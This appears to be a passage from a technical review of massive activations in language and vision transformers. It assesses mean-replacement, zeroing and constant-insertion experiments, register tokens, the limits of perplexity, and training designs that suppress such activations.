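The rise in perplexity is 0.55 nat, far less than in LLaMA2-7B, even though the researchers removed the values repeatedly. One possible reason is that the linear attention layers still pass information between tokens when full attention fails. But perplexity can understate the damage. The models lost little accuracy on PIQA, whose questions are short, but they lost most of their ability to find a particular fact in a longer text. Owen and colleagues report only perplexity for their zeroing experiments, so some models that look unharmed might have failed a retrieval test.

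Su and colleagues ran two further checks on the two models with the most full attention. Zeroing four random coordinates left performance near normal. Replacing the large values with a mean for each coordinate lowered retrieval accuracy. They report that this replacement suppressed the peaks, so the mean must have been well below the usual peak value. This makes the replacement closer to zeroing than to the mean replacement in the original experiment, so the lower accuracy doesn't contradict the earlier results.

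## What happens when the whole token vector is replaced?

Language models still predict text almost as well when stored constants replace everything that later tokens receive from the spike tokens. Chen and colleagues showed this in four models, and Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on image models.

### Why this is a stronger test

The original experiment overwrites two coordinates of each spike token's vector in LLaMA2-7B and leaves the other 4,094 unchanged. Those 4,094 still differ from text to text, so the model could be getting information from them. Although they make up only about 1% of the normalized vector's length in the earlier worked example, they could form a bigger share of what other tokens receive, because the value matrix shrinks the large, constant part of the vector to almost nothing.

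A spike token affects other tokens only through its keys and values. If an experimenter replaces all of these with constants from some layer onwards, the spike token can't pass any information about the text to other tokens in those layers.

How much information this removes depends on where the spike token is. The first token's vector reflects only that token's identity, but the first period has attended to the sentence before it, so its vector could hold a summary of that sentence. The test is therefore more demanding in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have spike tokens later in the text, than it would be in LLaMA2-13B.

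### The bias-vector hypothesis

Sun and colleagues described the massive activations themselves as the model's fixed biases. Chen and colleagues argue that the large numbers are only an intermediate step, and that the real bias is the spike token's entire vector after normalization. Their "bias vector hypothesis" is that, for every spike token,

x / RMS(x) ≈ b_k

Here x is the spike token's vector and b_k is one of the model's small set of constant vectors.

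If the hypothesis is right, a spike token's key and value hardly depend on the text, apart from the rotation that encodes the token's position in the key. A program could then compute both in advance and prevent the massive activations from forming. Chen and colleagues based a compression method, InsertQuant, on this idea.

### Clamping, inserting and restoring

InsertQuant has six steps. The layer numbers below are for LLaMA2-7B.

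1. Run the unmodified model on 64 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. For each kind of spike token, store its average key and value in every layer where massive activations persist. These averages are the templates.
2. Find the spike tokens in a new text. In layers 1 and 2, take the largest magnitude in each token's input to W_down, the last matrix of the feed-forward step. A token counts as a spike token if this number exceeds a set multiple of the median across all tokens. The first token always counts.
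3. Clamp the spike tokens by setting their inputs to W_down to zero. The massive activations then never enter the residual stream.
4. Choose a template for each spike token. If the text has as many spike tokens as the model has templates, assign them in order. Otherwise, give each token the template closest to its own vector.
5. In layers 3 to 31, insert the stored keys and values just before the attention step uses them.
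6. After layer 31, replace each spike token's vector in the residual stream with a stored average.

The last step is necessary because layer 31 normally cancels the massive activations that layer 2 writes, and clamping stops layer 2 from writing them. If layer 31 still subtracted its usual amount, the first token's largest coordinate would be near −2,557, and the last layer would receive a massive activation with the wrong sign. Layer 31 might add something else because its input has also changed, but the spike token's vector would still be far from normal after so many altered layers.

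This repair also deletes real variation, because the spike tokens' normalized vectors are no longer nearly constant in layer 32. After the repair, the model gives the same probabilities for the second token whatever the first token was.

### Results without compression

Chen and colleagues tested the procedure at 16-bit precision, where compression adds no error. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 in segments of 2,048 tokens and averaged accuracy over eight sets of common-sense questions.

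| Model | Perplexity, unmodified | Perplexity, constants inserted | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, constants inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 7.82 | 60.99% | 60.91% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.48 | 62.44% | 62.44% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.33 | 68.95% | 68.84% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.32 | 5.35 | 66.89% | 65.84% |

Log perplexity rises most in Mistral-7B, by about 0.006 nat. In LLaMA-2-7B it rises by about 0.002 nat per token, or roughly 4 nats over a 2,048-token piece. The predictions made at the two spike tokens could account for all 4 nats, because both now come largely from a template, so the other tokens' predictions may not have worsened at all.

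Replacing the spike token with its average lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 1.05 percentage points, so Chen and colleagues' claim that the replacement "perfectly preserves" performance is too strong for that model. The loss is unlikely to be numerical noise. In the same study, a compression method that rotates the model's vectors, which should make no difference at 16 bits, changed accuracy by at most 0.05 points in any of the four models.

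One possible cause is that the program picks the wrong template. Mixing up LLaMA-2-7B's two templates would do little harm because they are nearly identical, but Mistral-7B's three differ visibly. Many of the questions are short and may contain fewer than three spike tokens, so the program has to pick the closest template. Another possible cause is that spike tokens make up a larger share of a short text, so damage to their own vectors could matter more. The study doesn't test either explanation.

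Engineers care about the procedure because it keeps perplexity low when they store weights, activations, keys and values in 4 bits. Simple rounding raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity to about 5,860, while rounding with InsertQuant gave 6.31. The templates take up less than 1 MB, compared with 13.5 GB for the model.

### What this adds to the original experiment

The 16-bit results make it unlikely that LLaMA-2-7B depended on the 4,094 coordinates that the original experiment left unchanged. These coordinates were unavailable to other tokens from layer 3 to layer 31, yet perplexity barely changed.

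Replacing the whole vector still lets some information through. The first two layers run almost normally, so other tokens can get information from a period token before constants replace its vector. The text also determines which tokens receive constants and, in some cases, which template each one gets.

Both experiments also use stored averages, so they have the weaknesses of any test based on averages and cannot show whether a model could do without the spike token's usual effect on attention.

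PrefixQuant, a rival compression method, supplies the constant by storing the keys and values of a few fixed tokens and placing them before every text. This mostly stops the text's own tokens from developing massive activations. In Chen and colleagues' tests at 16 bits, LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47 and Mistral-7B's rose from 5.32 to 5.34. The constants come from actual tokens, not averages over texts, so the good results don't depend on averaging. But the model can still attend to the text's own tokens, so these tests can't show that it doesn't need their information.

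### Massive activations in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Every token can attend to every other, so no token has the special position that the first one has in a language model. Many of these models add a class token and use its final vector to classify the image.

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the large versions of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, but not in a third, MAE. As in language models, these activations occur in fixed coordinates, but the patches where they occur vary between images. In CLIP they first appear at layer 13 of 24. The researchers replaced the two largest activations at that layer and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Zeroing them lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 59.8%, while replacing them with their means left it at 75.5%.

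The pattern is the same as in LLaMA2, but zeroing does much less damage. The zeroed model still recognizes most images, whereas random guessing would score 0.1%. This may be partly because half of the model's layers have already run by the time the massive activations appear.

The large values can be in a token outside the image. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) identified a few units in the feed-forward steps of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, that produce patches with unusually large vectors. Zeroing those units lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, but accuracy stayed at 71.3% when the units' high values were moved to an extra blank token.

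Chen and colleagues also applied InsertQuant to image models, so that in later layers other tokens read only constants from the affected patches. At 16 bits, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 71.5% in CLIP and rose from 86.2% to 87.7% in the large DINOv2. They used only 1,000 images, so each change amounts to a net difference of 15 images.

### Do registers collect information about the image?

A register is an extra token that developers add to a vision transformer's input. It starts with the same learned value for every image, takes part in attention like any other token, and is normally thrown away at the end. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues introduced registers to vision transformers in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), after noticing that about 2% of DINOv2's patches, mostly in plain backgrounds, had vectors roughly ten times larger than normal.

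"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes that the model recycles uninformative patches to store and retrieve information about the whole image. As evidence, it reports that simple classifiers trained on the vector of a single patch identified types of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy from an unusually large vector, but only 17.1% from an ordinary one. The unusually large vectors disappeared in models trained with registers.

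Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed several of these findings in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, but did not confirm all of them in every model. In the large DINOv2, for example, some patches attract a lot of attention without having unusually large vectors.

Sun and colleagues tested whether models need the information in registers. In DINOv2 models with four registers, they replaced every register's whole vector, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images. The registers could then no longer pass on anything about the current image. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in the three smaller ones. Three MAE models with one register each showed no change. Sun and colleagues concluded that registers act as learned biases.

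A register can hold information that the model doesn't need for a task. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on a register of the large DINOv2, and it identified ImageNet categories with 83.1% accuracy. Yet setting all four registers to fixed values in a model of the same size and type lowered accuracy only from 86.3% to 86.2%. The class token can attend to the patches directly, so it may get the same information from them.

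In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) replaced registers with averages at layer 8 of the small DINOv2 and compared the patches' vectors before and after. Replacing one register barely changed the vectors, but replacing a second cut the cosine similarity between the original and changed vectors to about 0.5. This result is harder to reconcile with that of Sun and colleagues, who fixed all four registers in a small DINOv2 and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. A classifier can ignore many changes in the patches' vectors, which may explain part of the gap, but such a large change would normally be expected to do some harm.

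Other tasks do benefit from what registers hold. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a second network to rebuild images from DINOv2's patches and registers. A network given only the registers could recover some colour and texture but few objects. When they kept the patches and replaced the registers with their averages, a measure of visual error rose from 0.1044 to 0.1289. They conclude that registers may be dispensable for classification but not in general.

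That experiment replaces the registers only after DINOv2 has finished, so it shows that they contain information about the image but not whether DINOv2 itself uses it. It also doesn't separate registers with massive activations from those without, and in the largest DINOv2 only one of the four registers has them. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in image generators, the registers with the largest vectors held little meaningful information, while those with moderately sized vectors held much more. If DINOv2 works the same way, the register with massive activations could be nearly constant while the other three describe the image.

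## Does unchanged perplexity show that the values carry no information?

Unchanged perplexity shows only that a model predicts one collection of text about equally well when a constant replaces its massive activations. The values may still contain information about the input, and they demonstrably do in LLaMA2-13B. In other cases, mean replacement removes too little to change perplexity visibly. Most of these objections have good answers, but they come largely from other experiments.

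### What the overwritten values can depend on

When every text begins with a BOS token, that token's massive activations are always the same, so replacing them with their mean changes nothing. Perplexity would stay the same even if the model's predictions depended entirely on these activations.

In one of the cleanest results from Owen and colleagues, Mistral-7B with a BOS token had perplexities of 4.99, 8.48 and 8.47 on the three corpora, both before and after mean replacement. The perplexities had to match. This model's massive activations move to the BOS token when there is one, and their values there are the same for every input, so replacing them with their mean doesn't change them.

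| Overwritten token | What its massive activations can depend on |
|---|---|
| BOS token at the start | Nothing |
| First token of a text without BOS | Which token it is |
| Later spike token, such as the first period | All the text up to and including that token |

Even without a BOS token, the first position holds little information. One token out of 32,000 can supply at most ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. A predictor with exactly correct probabilities would therefore lose at most 10.4 nats, on average, over a whole passage if it had no access to the first token. Chen and colleagues found the same perplexity as Sun and colleagues for the unmodified LLaMA2-7B using passages of 2,048 tokens, so Sun and colleagues probably used that length too. The loss would then be at most about 0.005 nat per token, and probably far less, since one word gives little information about most of what follows. If the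 loss over the whole passage were 2 nats, LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on WikiText would rise from 4.88 to about 4.885.

LLaMA2-13B's massive activations are all at the first token, so its unchanged perplexity after mean replacement is good evidence that the mean is not a misleading value, but weak evidence about whether the original values carry information.

The same limit applies to comparisons between tasks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that massive activations in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, appear at the same layer for mathematics, logic and open-ended text, and for inputs of 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. However, the first token's vector depends only on which token comes first, so neither the task nor the input length can affect it.

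Periods and newlines are a better test, because by layer 2 they have had two chances to gather information from earlier tokens. Mean replacement also hardly affected LLaMA2-7B, which has a spike token at the first period, and this is the best reply to the objection. The original experiment may not have overwritten that token correctly, but Chen and colleagues replaced everything later tokens receive from it and still found almost no change.

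The period may also have gathered little information from other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that delimiters' starting vectors point in nearly the same direction as RMSNorm's learned multipliers. Normalization therefore makes these vectors unusually large, which helps explain why delimiters attend mostly to themselves in many early heads.

### The overwrite keeps the location

Mean replacement changes the size of massive activations but not their location or number, which can both depend on the text. In LLaMA2-70B, for example, a massive activation can distinguish a digit in a date from the same digit elsewhere, and replacing its value with the mean, which is also large, preserves that distinction.

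The locations also depend on training. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations disappeared from newlines in Mixtral-8x7B after instruction tuning.

Mao and colleagues showed that one coordinate can control whether massive activations appear and how large they are. They fed random numbers into the feed-forward step that produces massive activations. Massive activations appeared in the output when they swapped the largest number into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742. Larger values in coordinate 894 produced larger massive activations. Mean replacement removes this variation in size but keeps the information about whether the coordinate passed the threshold.

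Separate averages preserve more information than a single one. If first tokens and later tokens each have their own average, later layers can still use the replacement value to distinguish the two. A separate average for each punctuation mark would preserve even more. But a single average for all spike tokens could insert a misleading value, so experimenters have to balance that risk against the risk of leaving information in.

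One reply is that a bias can have a fixed value even if the model determines where it appears. Some models also seem to depend little on which of the text's own tokens have massive activations. PrefixQuant mostly prevents massive activations in those tokens, yet it hardly changed perplexity in LLaMA-2-7B or Mistral-7B.

### Absent information and unused information

Sun and colleagues' measurements show that LLaMA2-13B's massive activations contain information. Without a BOS token, the largest one has a standard deviation of 14.6 across 100 texts. This variation must come from differences between the texts' first tokens, so the value contains information about the first token.

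We can estimate how much. In float16, neighbouring numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are 1 apart. If the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the model stores them in steps of size Δ, the information in one value is about

ln(σ × √(2πe) / Δ) = ln(14.6 × 4.13 / 1) ≈ 4.1 nats

That is less than half of the 10.4 nats needed to identify one of 32,000 equally likely tokens, but it is well above zero, so "input agnostic" is too strong a description of the values themselves.

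The model may still be unable to use this information, because RMSNorm removes nearly all of the variation in a spike token's large values if they keep a fixed ratio to one another. Mean replacement would then remove only variation that the model already discards.

A probe for the first token's identity would show whether the massive activations carry no information or carry information that the model doesn't use. A researcher could run the model on each of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens as a one-token input, record the two massive activations, and count the tokens whose pair of values is unique. A lookup table would be enough for this probe because a given first token always produces the same values. The researcher would then repeat the count for the same two coordinates after RMSNorm. If most tokens were distinguishable before normalization but few were afterwards, the information would be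 present in the residual stream but largely unavailable to attention.

For periods, the researcher would need to train a classifier, perhaps to predict the length or topic of the preceding sentence from the two values. The researcher could then run the final test on new texts, with shuffled labels as a baseline.

Even if a probe could extract information from these values, the model might not use it. In DINOv2, a classifier could identify image categories from a register, yet setting the registers to fixed values hardly changed the model's accuracy. An engineer can therefore replace a computed value with a stored constant even if the value carries information, as long as the model doesn't use that information.

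A constant can also affect how a model uses information stored elsewhere. *Mind the Spike* (2026) examines models that process both images and text. In these models, the text's spike token has a small value vector that is nearly the same for every input, but the attention the token receives changes what information the model can retrieve with its remaining attention. Because mean replacement preserves such effects, it can't measure them.

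### Damage to a few predictions

Perplexity is an average, and a small change in it can hide large changes in a few predictions. For LLaMA2-7B on PG-19, mean replacement raised perplexity from 8.57 to 8.59. Suppose it left 999 predictions in every 1,000 exactly as they were and raised the loss on the remaining one by 2 nats, which would cut a probability of 50% to about 7%. The average loss would rise by 0.002 nat, and

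8.57 × exp(0.002) ≈ 8.59

A book of 69,000 words would then contain at least 69 badly damaged predictions. But perplexity would be the same if the loss rose by 0.002 nat at every token, which would hardly matter, so the published figures don't show which of the two happened.

Because the perplexities are rounded, the rise on PG-19 could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.0035 nat per token. On WikiText, where LLaMA2-7B's perplexity was 5.47 before and after the change, rounding could hide a rise of nearly 0.002 nat per token. Over the test set's roughly 246,000 tokens, that would allow more than 200 predictions to get worse by 2 nats each.

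Neither Sun and colleagues nor Owen and colleagues give error bars for these perplexities. Losses vary greatly between tokens. If their standard deviation is 3 nats, the average over 250,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.006 nat, which is larger than the whole effect. But both versions of the model are tested on the same text, so we can subtract their losses token by token. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 nat, the standard error falls to 0.0001 nat. Both standard deviations are invented for illustration. Tokens in one document are not independent, so a real analysis should resample whole documents.

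#### Changes that cancel

Better and worse predictions can also cancel out in an average. In Falcon-7B with a BOS token, mean replacement lowered perplexity on PG-19 from 22.07 to 22.05. Some predictions must have improved, but an unknown number may have become worse.

Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and an overwrite reverses the two. If each word is correct half the time, the average loss is 0.71 nat before and after. A comparison with the model's original predictions would detect the change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

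D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the original probability of token x and q(x) is its probability after the overwrite. D is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it is never negative, so changes at different tokens can't cancel. In this example, D is 0.08 nat.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result about how a wide class of transformers copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model can copy arbitrarily long stretches of one string with near certainty, it must copy some other strings wrongly while its log perplexity approaches zero. For example, a model might copy the first 999 bits of a string perfectly but give the correct last bit a probability of 0.001. Its average loss over the 1,000 bits is only about 0.007 nat, but the copy is wrong. The researchers observed the same pattern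 in a small model they trained and, with noisier results, in Gemma 3 4B.

A change in confidence can hide a loss of accuracy in perplexity, even without averaging over a long text. Suppose one model always gives its preferred answer a probability of 99% and is right 93% of the time, for a loss of 0.332 nat. A second model gives its preferred answer 90% and is right 90% of the time, for a loss of 0.325 nat. An overwrite that turned the first model into the second would slightly improve perplexity while lowering accuracy by three percentage points.

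The best evidence against large hidden changes in individual predictions is that accuracy also hardly changed in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Such changes would have had to cancel out on three corpora and across five question sets. That seems unlikely, but a few rare predictions could still have been damaged.

### What ordinary text can miss

Most tokens in ordinary text are predictable from the words just before them. A model can therefore lose some of its ability to find a distant fact without much change in perplexity. *Giraffe* (2023), a study of methods for extending the length of text a model can handle, compared perplexity with a task in which the model must retrieve a particular line from a long list. Perplexity was less sensitive to declines in how well models used context, and it ranked the models differently. Veličković and colleagues cite later studies with similar findings,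 including one in which models kept a low perplexity although they could not access the relevant information.

Sun and colleagues' question sets don't fill this gap, because none of the five requires the model to find a fact thousands of tokens back. BoolQ requires it to read a passage, but only a short one. Su and colleagues' retrieval test on hybrid models doesn't fill the gap either, because their mean values were well below the usual peak values.

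Results from English test corpora also provide little evidence about how the models handle inputs that begin with rare tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, 113 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens do not become spike tokens in first position, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 2,477 of 152,064 do not. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that most of these exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text. English test corpora contain almost no passages that begin with them.

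#### Massive values in queries and keys

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, report damage that depends strongly on the task. Their "massive values" are in the queries and keys inside attention heads. For each head, they measured the size of each coordinate over the whole text and counted it as massive if it was more than five times the head's average. These coordinates are large across many tokens, which makes them more like outlier features than massive activations, so the results don't directly show whether massive activations carry information from the text.

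The two phenomena also don't always occur together. GPT-2 and OPT have massive activations but lack this pattern in their queries and keys. Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to rotary position encoding, which marks word order by rotating queries and keys. Neither model uses this method. In models that do, the pattern is present from the first layer, before massive activations appear.

For each token and head, they overwrote the largest entry of the query and key while the model read the prompt. In a control, they overwrote small entries instead. Llama3-8B's accuracy changed as follows:

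| Test | Unmodified | Large entries overwritten | Small entries overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Finding a 6-digit key in up to 128 tokens | 100% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Finding a 12-digit key in up to 256 tokens | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Facts about art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% |

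Performance fell much more on tasks that depend on the prompt than on questions about stored facts. In another test, the prompt falsely stated that a city had moved to a different country. The unmodified model answered correctly only about half the time, while the modified model did better, apparently because it did not use the false statement.

Part of the damage is probably more general. Film reviews have two possible labels, so a score of 11% is far below chance and suggests the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its output also became repetitive.

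These results don't contradict those from mean replacement of massive activations. The mean that Jin and colleagues used was the average of the whole query table, where most entries are small. Writing zero instead gave a similar GSM8K score of 1.6%. The damage also showed up in perplexity, which rose to about 80 on the film reviews.

*Massive Activations in DroPE* (Africa, 2026) reports an informal replication on LLaMA-2-7B. Zeroing the large query and key coordinates raised perplexity from 1.30 to 1,508 and lowered accuracy at finding a hidden number from 100% to 0% in 20 trials. Zeroing random coordinates raised perplexity only to 1.31. Both studies give a reason to test retrieval in future work on massive activations, but neither shows that mean replacement would impair retrieval.

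### When a different value works better

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that changing the vectors that contain massive activations sometimes improves the model, which should not happen if these activations worked best as fixed constants. The researchers argue that the first token's nearly constant direction makes attention too rigid, and they developed WeMask to make it less so. After massive activations appear, WeMask edits the first token's vector just before each attention step, zeroing the coordinates with the largest learned RMSNorm multipliers.

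They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on instructions, then applied WeMask without further training. The table gives the average accuracy on five question sets.

| Share of coordinates zeroed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.43% |
| 10% | 64.91% |
| 30% | 64.88% |
| 50% | 64.74% |
| 70% | 64.63% |
| 100% | 37.89% |

The best average is only 0.48 points above the original. The largest gain at the 10% setting was on ARC-Challenge, from 86.69% to 87.54%, which is ten more correct answers out of 1,172. The published error margins come from three runs with different random seeds and are often zero, so they don't measure the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of questions.

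The mathematics results are noisier. On 90 problems from three years of the AIME, an American school competition, the score rose from 5.92 ± 2.57% to 7.61 ± 2.23% at the best setting, a gain of about one and a half problems. The gain on GSM8K was clearer, from 20.26 ± 0.43% to about 22% at most settings. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, WeMask without further training slightly lowered all five scores, including OpenBookQA, which fell from 80.0% to 79.2%.

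The effect of zeroing depends on which coordinates are chosen. Zeroing those with the largest magnitudes reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PIQA from 80.30% to 49.24%, about what guessing would give, while zeroing random coordinates reduced it to 56.02%. WeMask scored 81.03%, but the researchers chose the share of coordinates that did best on each benchmark, which favours their method.

These gains do not show that the model benefits from information in the first token's vector. Under causal attention, that vector cannot depend on later tokens, whichever coordinates WeMask removes. If the first token is the same in every prompt, WeMask replaces one constant vector with another. A simpler interpretation is that the usual constant attracts slightly too much attention for some tasks, and that a weaker attention sink works a little better. Consistent with this, the researchers found that WeMask weakened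 the sink without removing it. The gains are therefore evidence that the usual constant is not always the best one, which is compatible with its being a bias.

### A stronger test

A better experiment would use texts in which the overwritten values can vary, and would replace each spike token's massive activations with those of a similar token in another, randomly drawn text. It would report results for first tokens and delimiters separately. The researcher could also test the role of normalization by copying both values from the same text, which keeps their ratio natural, and then copying each from a different text, which may change the ratio. If only the second replacement harms the model's predictions, that would suggest that the model is sensitive to the ratio and not to the overall scale.

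The next step is a dose-response curve between zero and the mean. Most of the interesting range is close to zero, because RMSNorm hides changes in scale until the large values become comparable with the rest of the vector. With the LLaMA2-7B averages and ordinary coordinates of about 0.5, the calculation gives:

| Share of the mean | Large values | Cosine with the usual normalized vector |
|---|---|---|
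| 100% | 2,557 and −1,507 | 1 |
| 10% | 256 and −151 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 26 and −15 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 and −1.5 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0 and 0 | 0.01 |

Tests at 25%, 50% and 75% of the mean would therefore miss the transition. At 10% of the mean, layer 31, near the end of the model, would still receive almost its usual input and subtract about its usual amount, leaving an erroneous value near −2,300. The experimenter must prevent this, for example by adding the missing 90% back just before the subtraction.

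Each overwrite also needs a random control of the same size, which the original experiment lacked. Zeroing both values moves the spike token's vector by about 2,970, while mean replacement typically moves it by about 164. One control would move the same token's vector in a random direction by the same distance as the overwrite, and a second would make the original change at an ordinary token. Together, they would separate the effects of size, coordinate and token.

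*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), which studies attention heads that copy information from earlier text, is a useful example for this part of the design. Zeroing more of these heads' slowly rotating coordinates gradually reduced recall, from 1.00 to 0.18 with 32 of 128 zeroed. Zeroing 32 random coordinates left recall at 0.98, and the intervention had no effect on other heads in the same layers.

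The overwrite should also cover several layers, so that later layers cannot rebuild the original values. In LLaMA2-7B, this means repeating it up to layer 31, where the values are cancelled. In the WeMask results, hiding the first token's whole vector from attention in every later layer reduced average accuracy to 37.89%, but hiding it in only one layer did not reduce accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test. The tasks also differed, so this comparison only suggests that the number of layers matters.

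Finally, the researcher should save the loss and the divergence from the original predictions at every token, on both ordinary text and long retrieval tasks. The most informative tokens are the ones the model can predict only by using something before the first period. If resampling the period's values raised the loss mainly at these tokens, and a random change of the same size did not, that would be good evidence that the massive activations carry information the model uses.

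## Does language modelling need massive activations, or only models trained with them?

Language modelling apparently doesn't need massive activations. Several groups have trained models with much smaller massive activations or none, and most of these models predict text about as well as ordinary ones. A model that has developed massive activations can still fail if they are removed, because its weights adapted to them during training.

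### Dependence and need

Training adjusts all of a model's weights together, so LLaMA2-7B's attention heads adapted to a first-token vector that contained two huge numbers. Zeroing removes those numbers without changing the heads. The collapse therefore shows how much the trained model depends on its massive activations, but not how well a comparable model that never developed any could have done.

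The need for massive activations is the extra loss that the best comparable model without them would have. Dependence only puts an upper limit on need, because the zeroed model has no massive activations and the best such model can't do worse. For LLaMA2-13B on WikiText, the limit is about 7 nats, but the need could be zero. It was zero for model A in the earlier toy example, because an equivalent version of that model had no large value.

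To test whether language modelling needs massive activations, researchers have to change a model's design, train it from scratch and compare it with an ordinary model trained on the same data.

### Explicit biases in GPT-2

Sun and colleagues ran such an experiment in their 2024 paper. They suspected that models build massive activations to give attention a constant key and value. They therefore supplied both directly, as learned parameters k′ and v′ in every attention head:

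Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V ; v′ᵀ]

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of one key. The formula adds to each head an imaginary token whose key and value are the same for every text. Softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1, so attention on the imaginary token leaves less for the real ones.

They trained three small GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens each: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with the explicit biases. All three scored 3.04 on validation text. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is almost certainly the loss in nats, which would make the perplexity about 21. Massive activations developed in the first two models but not in the one with explicit biases, where most of the attention went to k′ even in the first layer.

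Three other kinds of bias failed to prevent massive activations. One fixed k′ and v′ at zero, another added an extra learned coordinate to the queries and keys, and the third added a constant v′ to each head's output. The third failure suggests that adding a constant to the attention output isn't enough. With a learned k′, the weight on v′ depends on the query, so a head can reduce its attention to real tokens at some positions and not others.

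However, GPT-2 is a weak test of whether language modelling needs massive activations. Zeroing them barely affects the released GPT-2 models, so these models must already have little need for them. A model like LLaMA2, whose performance collapses when its massive activations are zeroed, would be a better test.

### A mixed result in a larger model

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a GPT-2 model trained on 50 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model trained on 100 billion tokens. In GPT-2, the explicit biases again greatly reduced the largest activations. But the model scored lower than the standard one throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings.

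In the LLaMA model, the biases did not reduce the largest activation. Attention went to the imaginary token in layers 3 to 6, then returned to the BOS token.

The researchers tried two other changes. Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalization step with γ · tanh(αx) + β, which treats every coordinate separately, so one large value can't shrink the others. Target Variance Rescaling (variance rescaling) adjusts the weights during training to keep their spread near a chosen value. The table gives the results for the LLaMA model, with accuracy averaged over seven tasks.

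| Change | Largest activation | Median | Mean accuracy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% | 52.5% |
| Explicit biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% | 50.3% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% | 50.7% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Explicit biases and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| Dynamic Tanh and rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% | 50.9% |

Dynamic Tanh removed the massive activations but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points. Variance rescaling alone made them much smaller and raised accuracy, but the largest was still more than 1,000 times the median.

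Owen and colleagues conclude that the two combinations suppress massive activations while preserving performance. This is true relative to the unmodified model, but variance rescaling improves accuracy by itself, so the model with only rescaling is the fairer baseline. Adding explicit biases to that model lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and adding Dynamic Tanh lowered it by 2.2. The Dynamic Tanh model also used a different rescaling target, which may explain part of its lower accuracy.

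The failure of explicit biases is also less clear than it seems. They raised the median activation to 3.1, so although the largest activation grew too, it was only about 490 times the median. If both figures come from the same hidden state, the model no longer meets the 1,000-times condition for massive activations.

### Changing the normalization in 7-billion-parameter models

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models the size of LLaMA2-7B from scratch. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens according to the main text, but the appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is only 10 billion. It is unclear which figure is right, but both are much lower than the number of tokens Meta used to train LLaMA2-7B.

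The standard design normalizes the input of each attention or feed-forward step but not its output, so a single step can add a huge number to the residual stream. "Sandwich" normalization also applies RMSNorm to the output, which limits what each step can add. One variant kept this output normalization but normalized only the queries and keys on the input side. A third model used Dynamic Tanh. The researchers measured perplexity on C4.

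| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with an attention sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with query and key normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three modified models predicted text slightly better than the standard one. Sandwich normalization lowered log perplexity by about 0.03 nat, and the other two changes lowered it by about 0.01. The model with a largest activation of 92 has no massive activations. The other two may still have them, because their largest activations exceed 100 and the paper gives no medians, but even 520 is less than a seventh of the standard model's largest value.

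All three models still had attention sinks, even without the massive activations that normalization usually turns into sinks. With Dynamic Tanh, the first token was still the main target of attention, although the researchers don't identify exactly how this happens.

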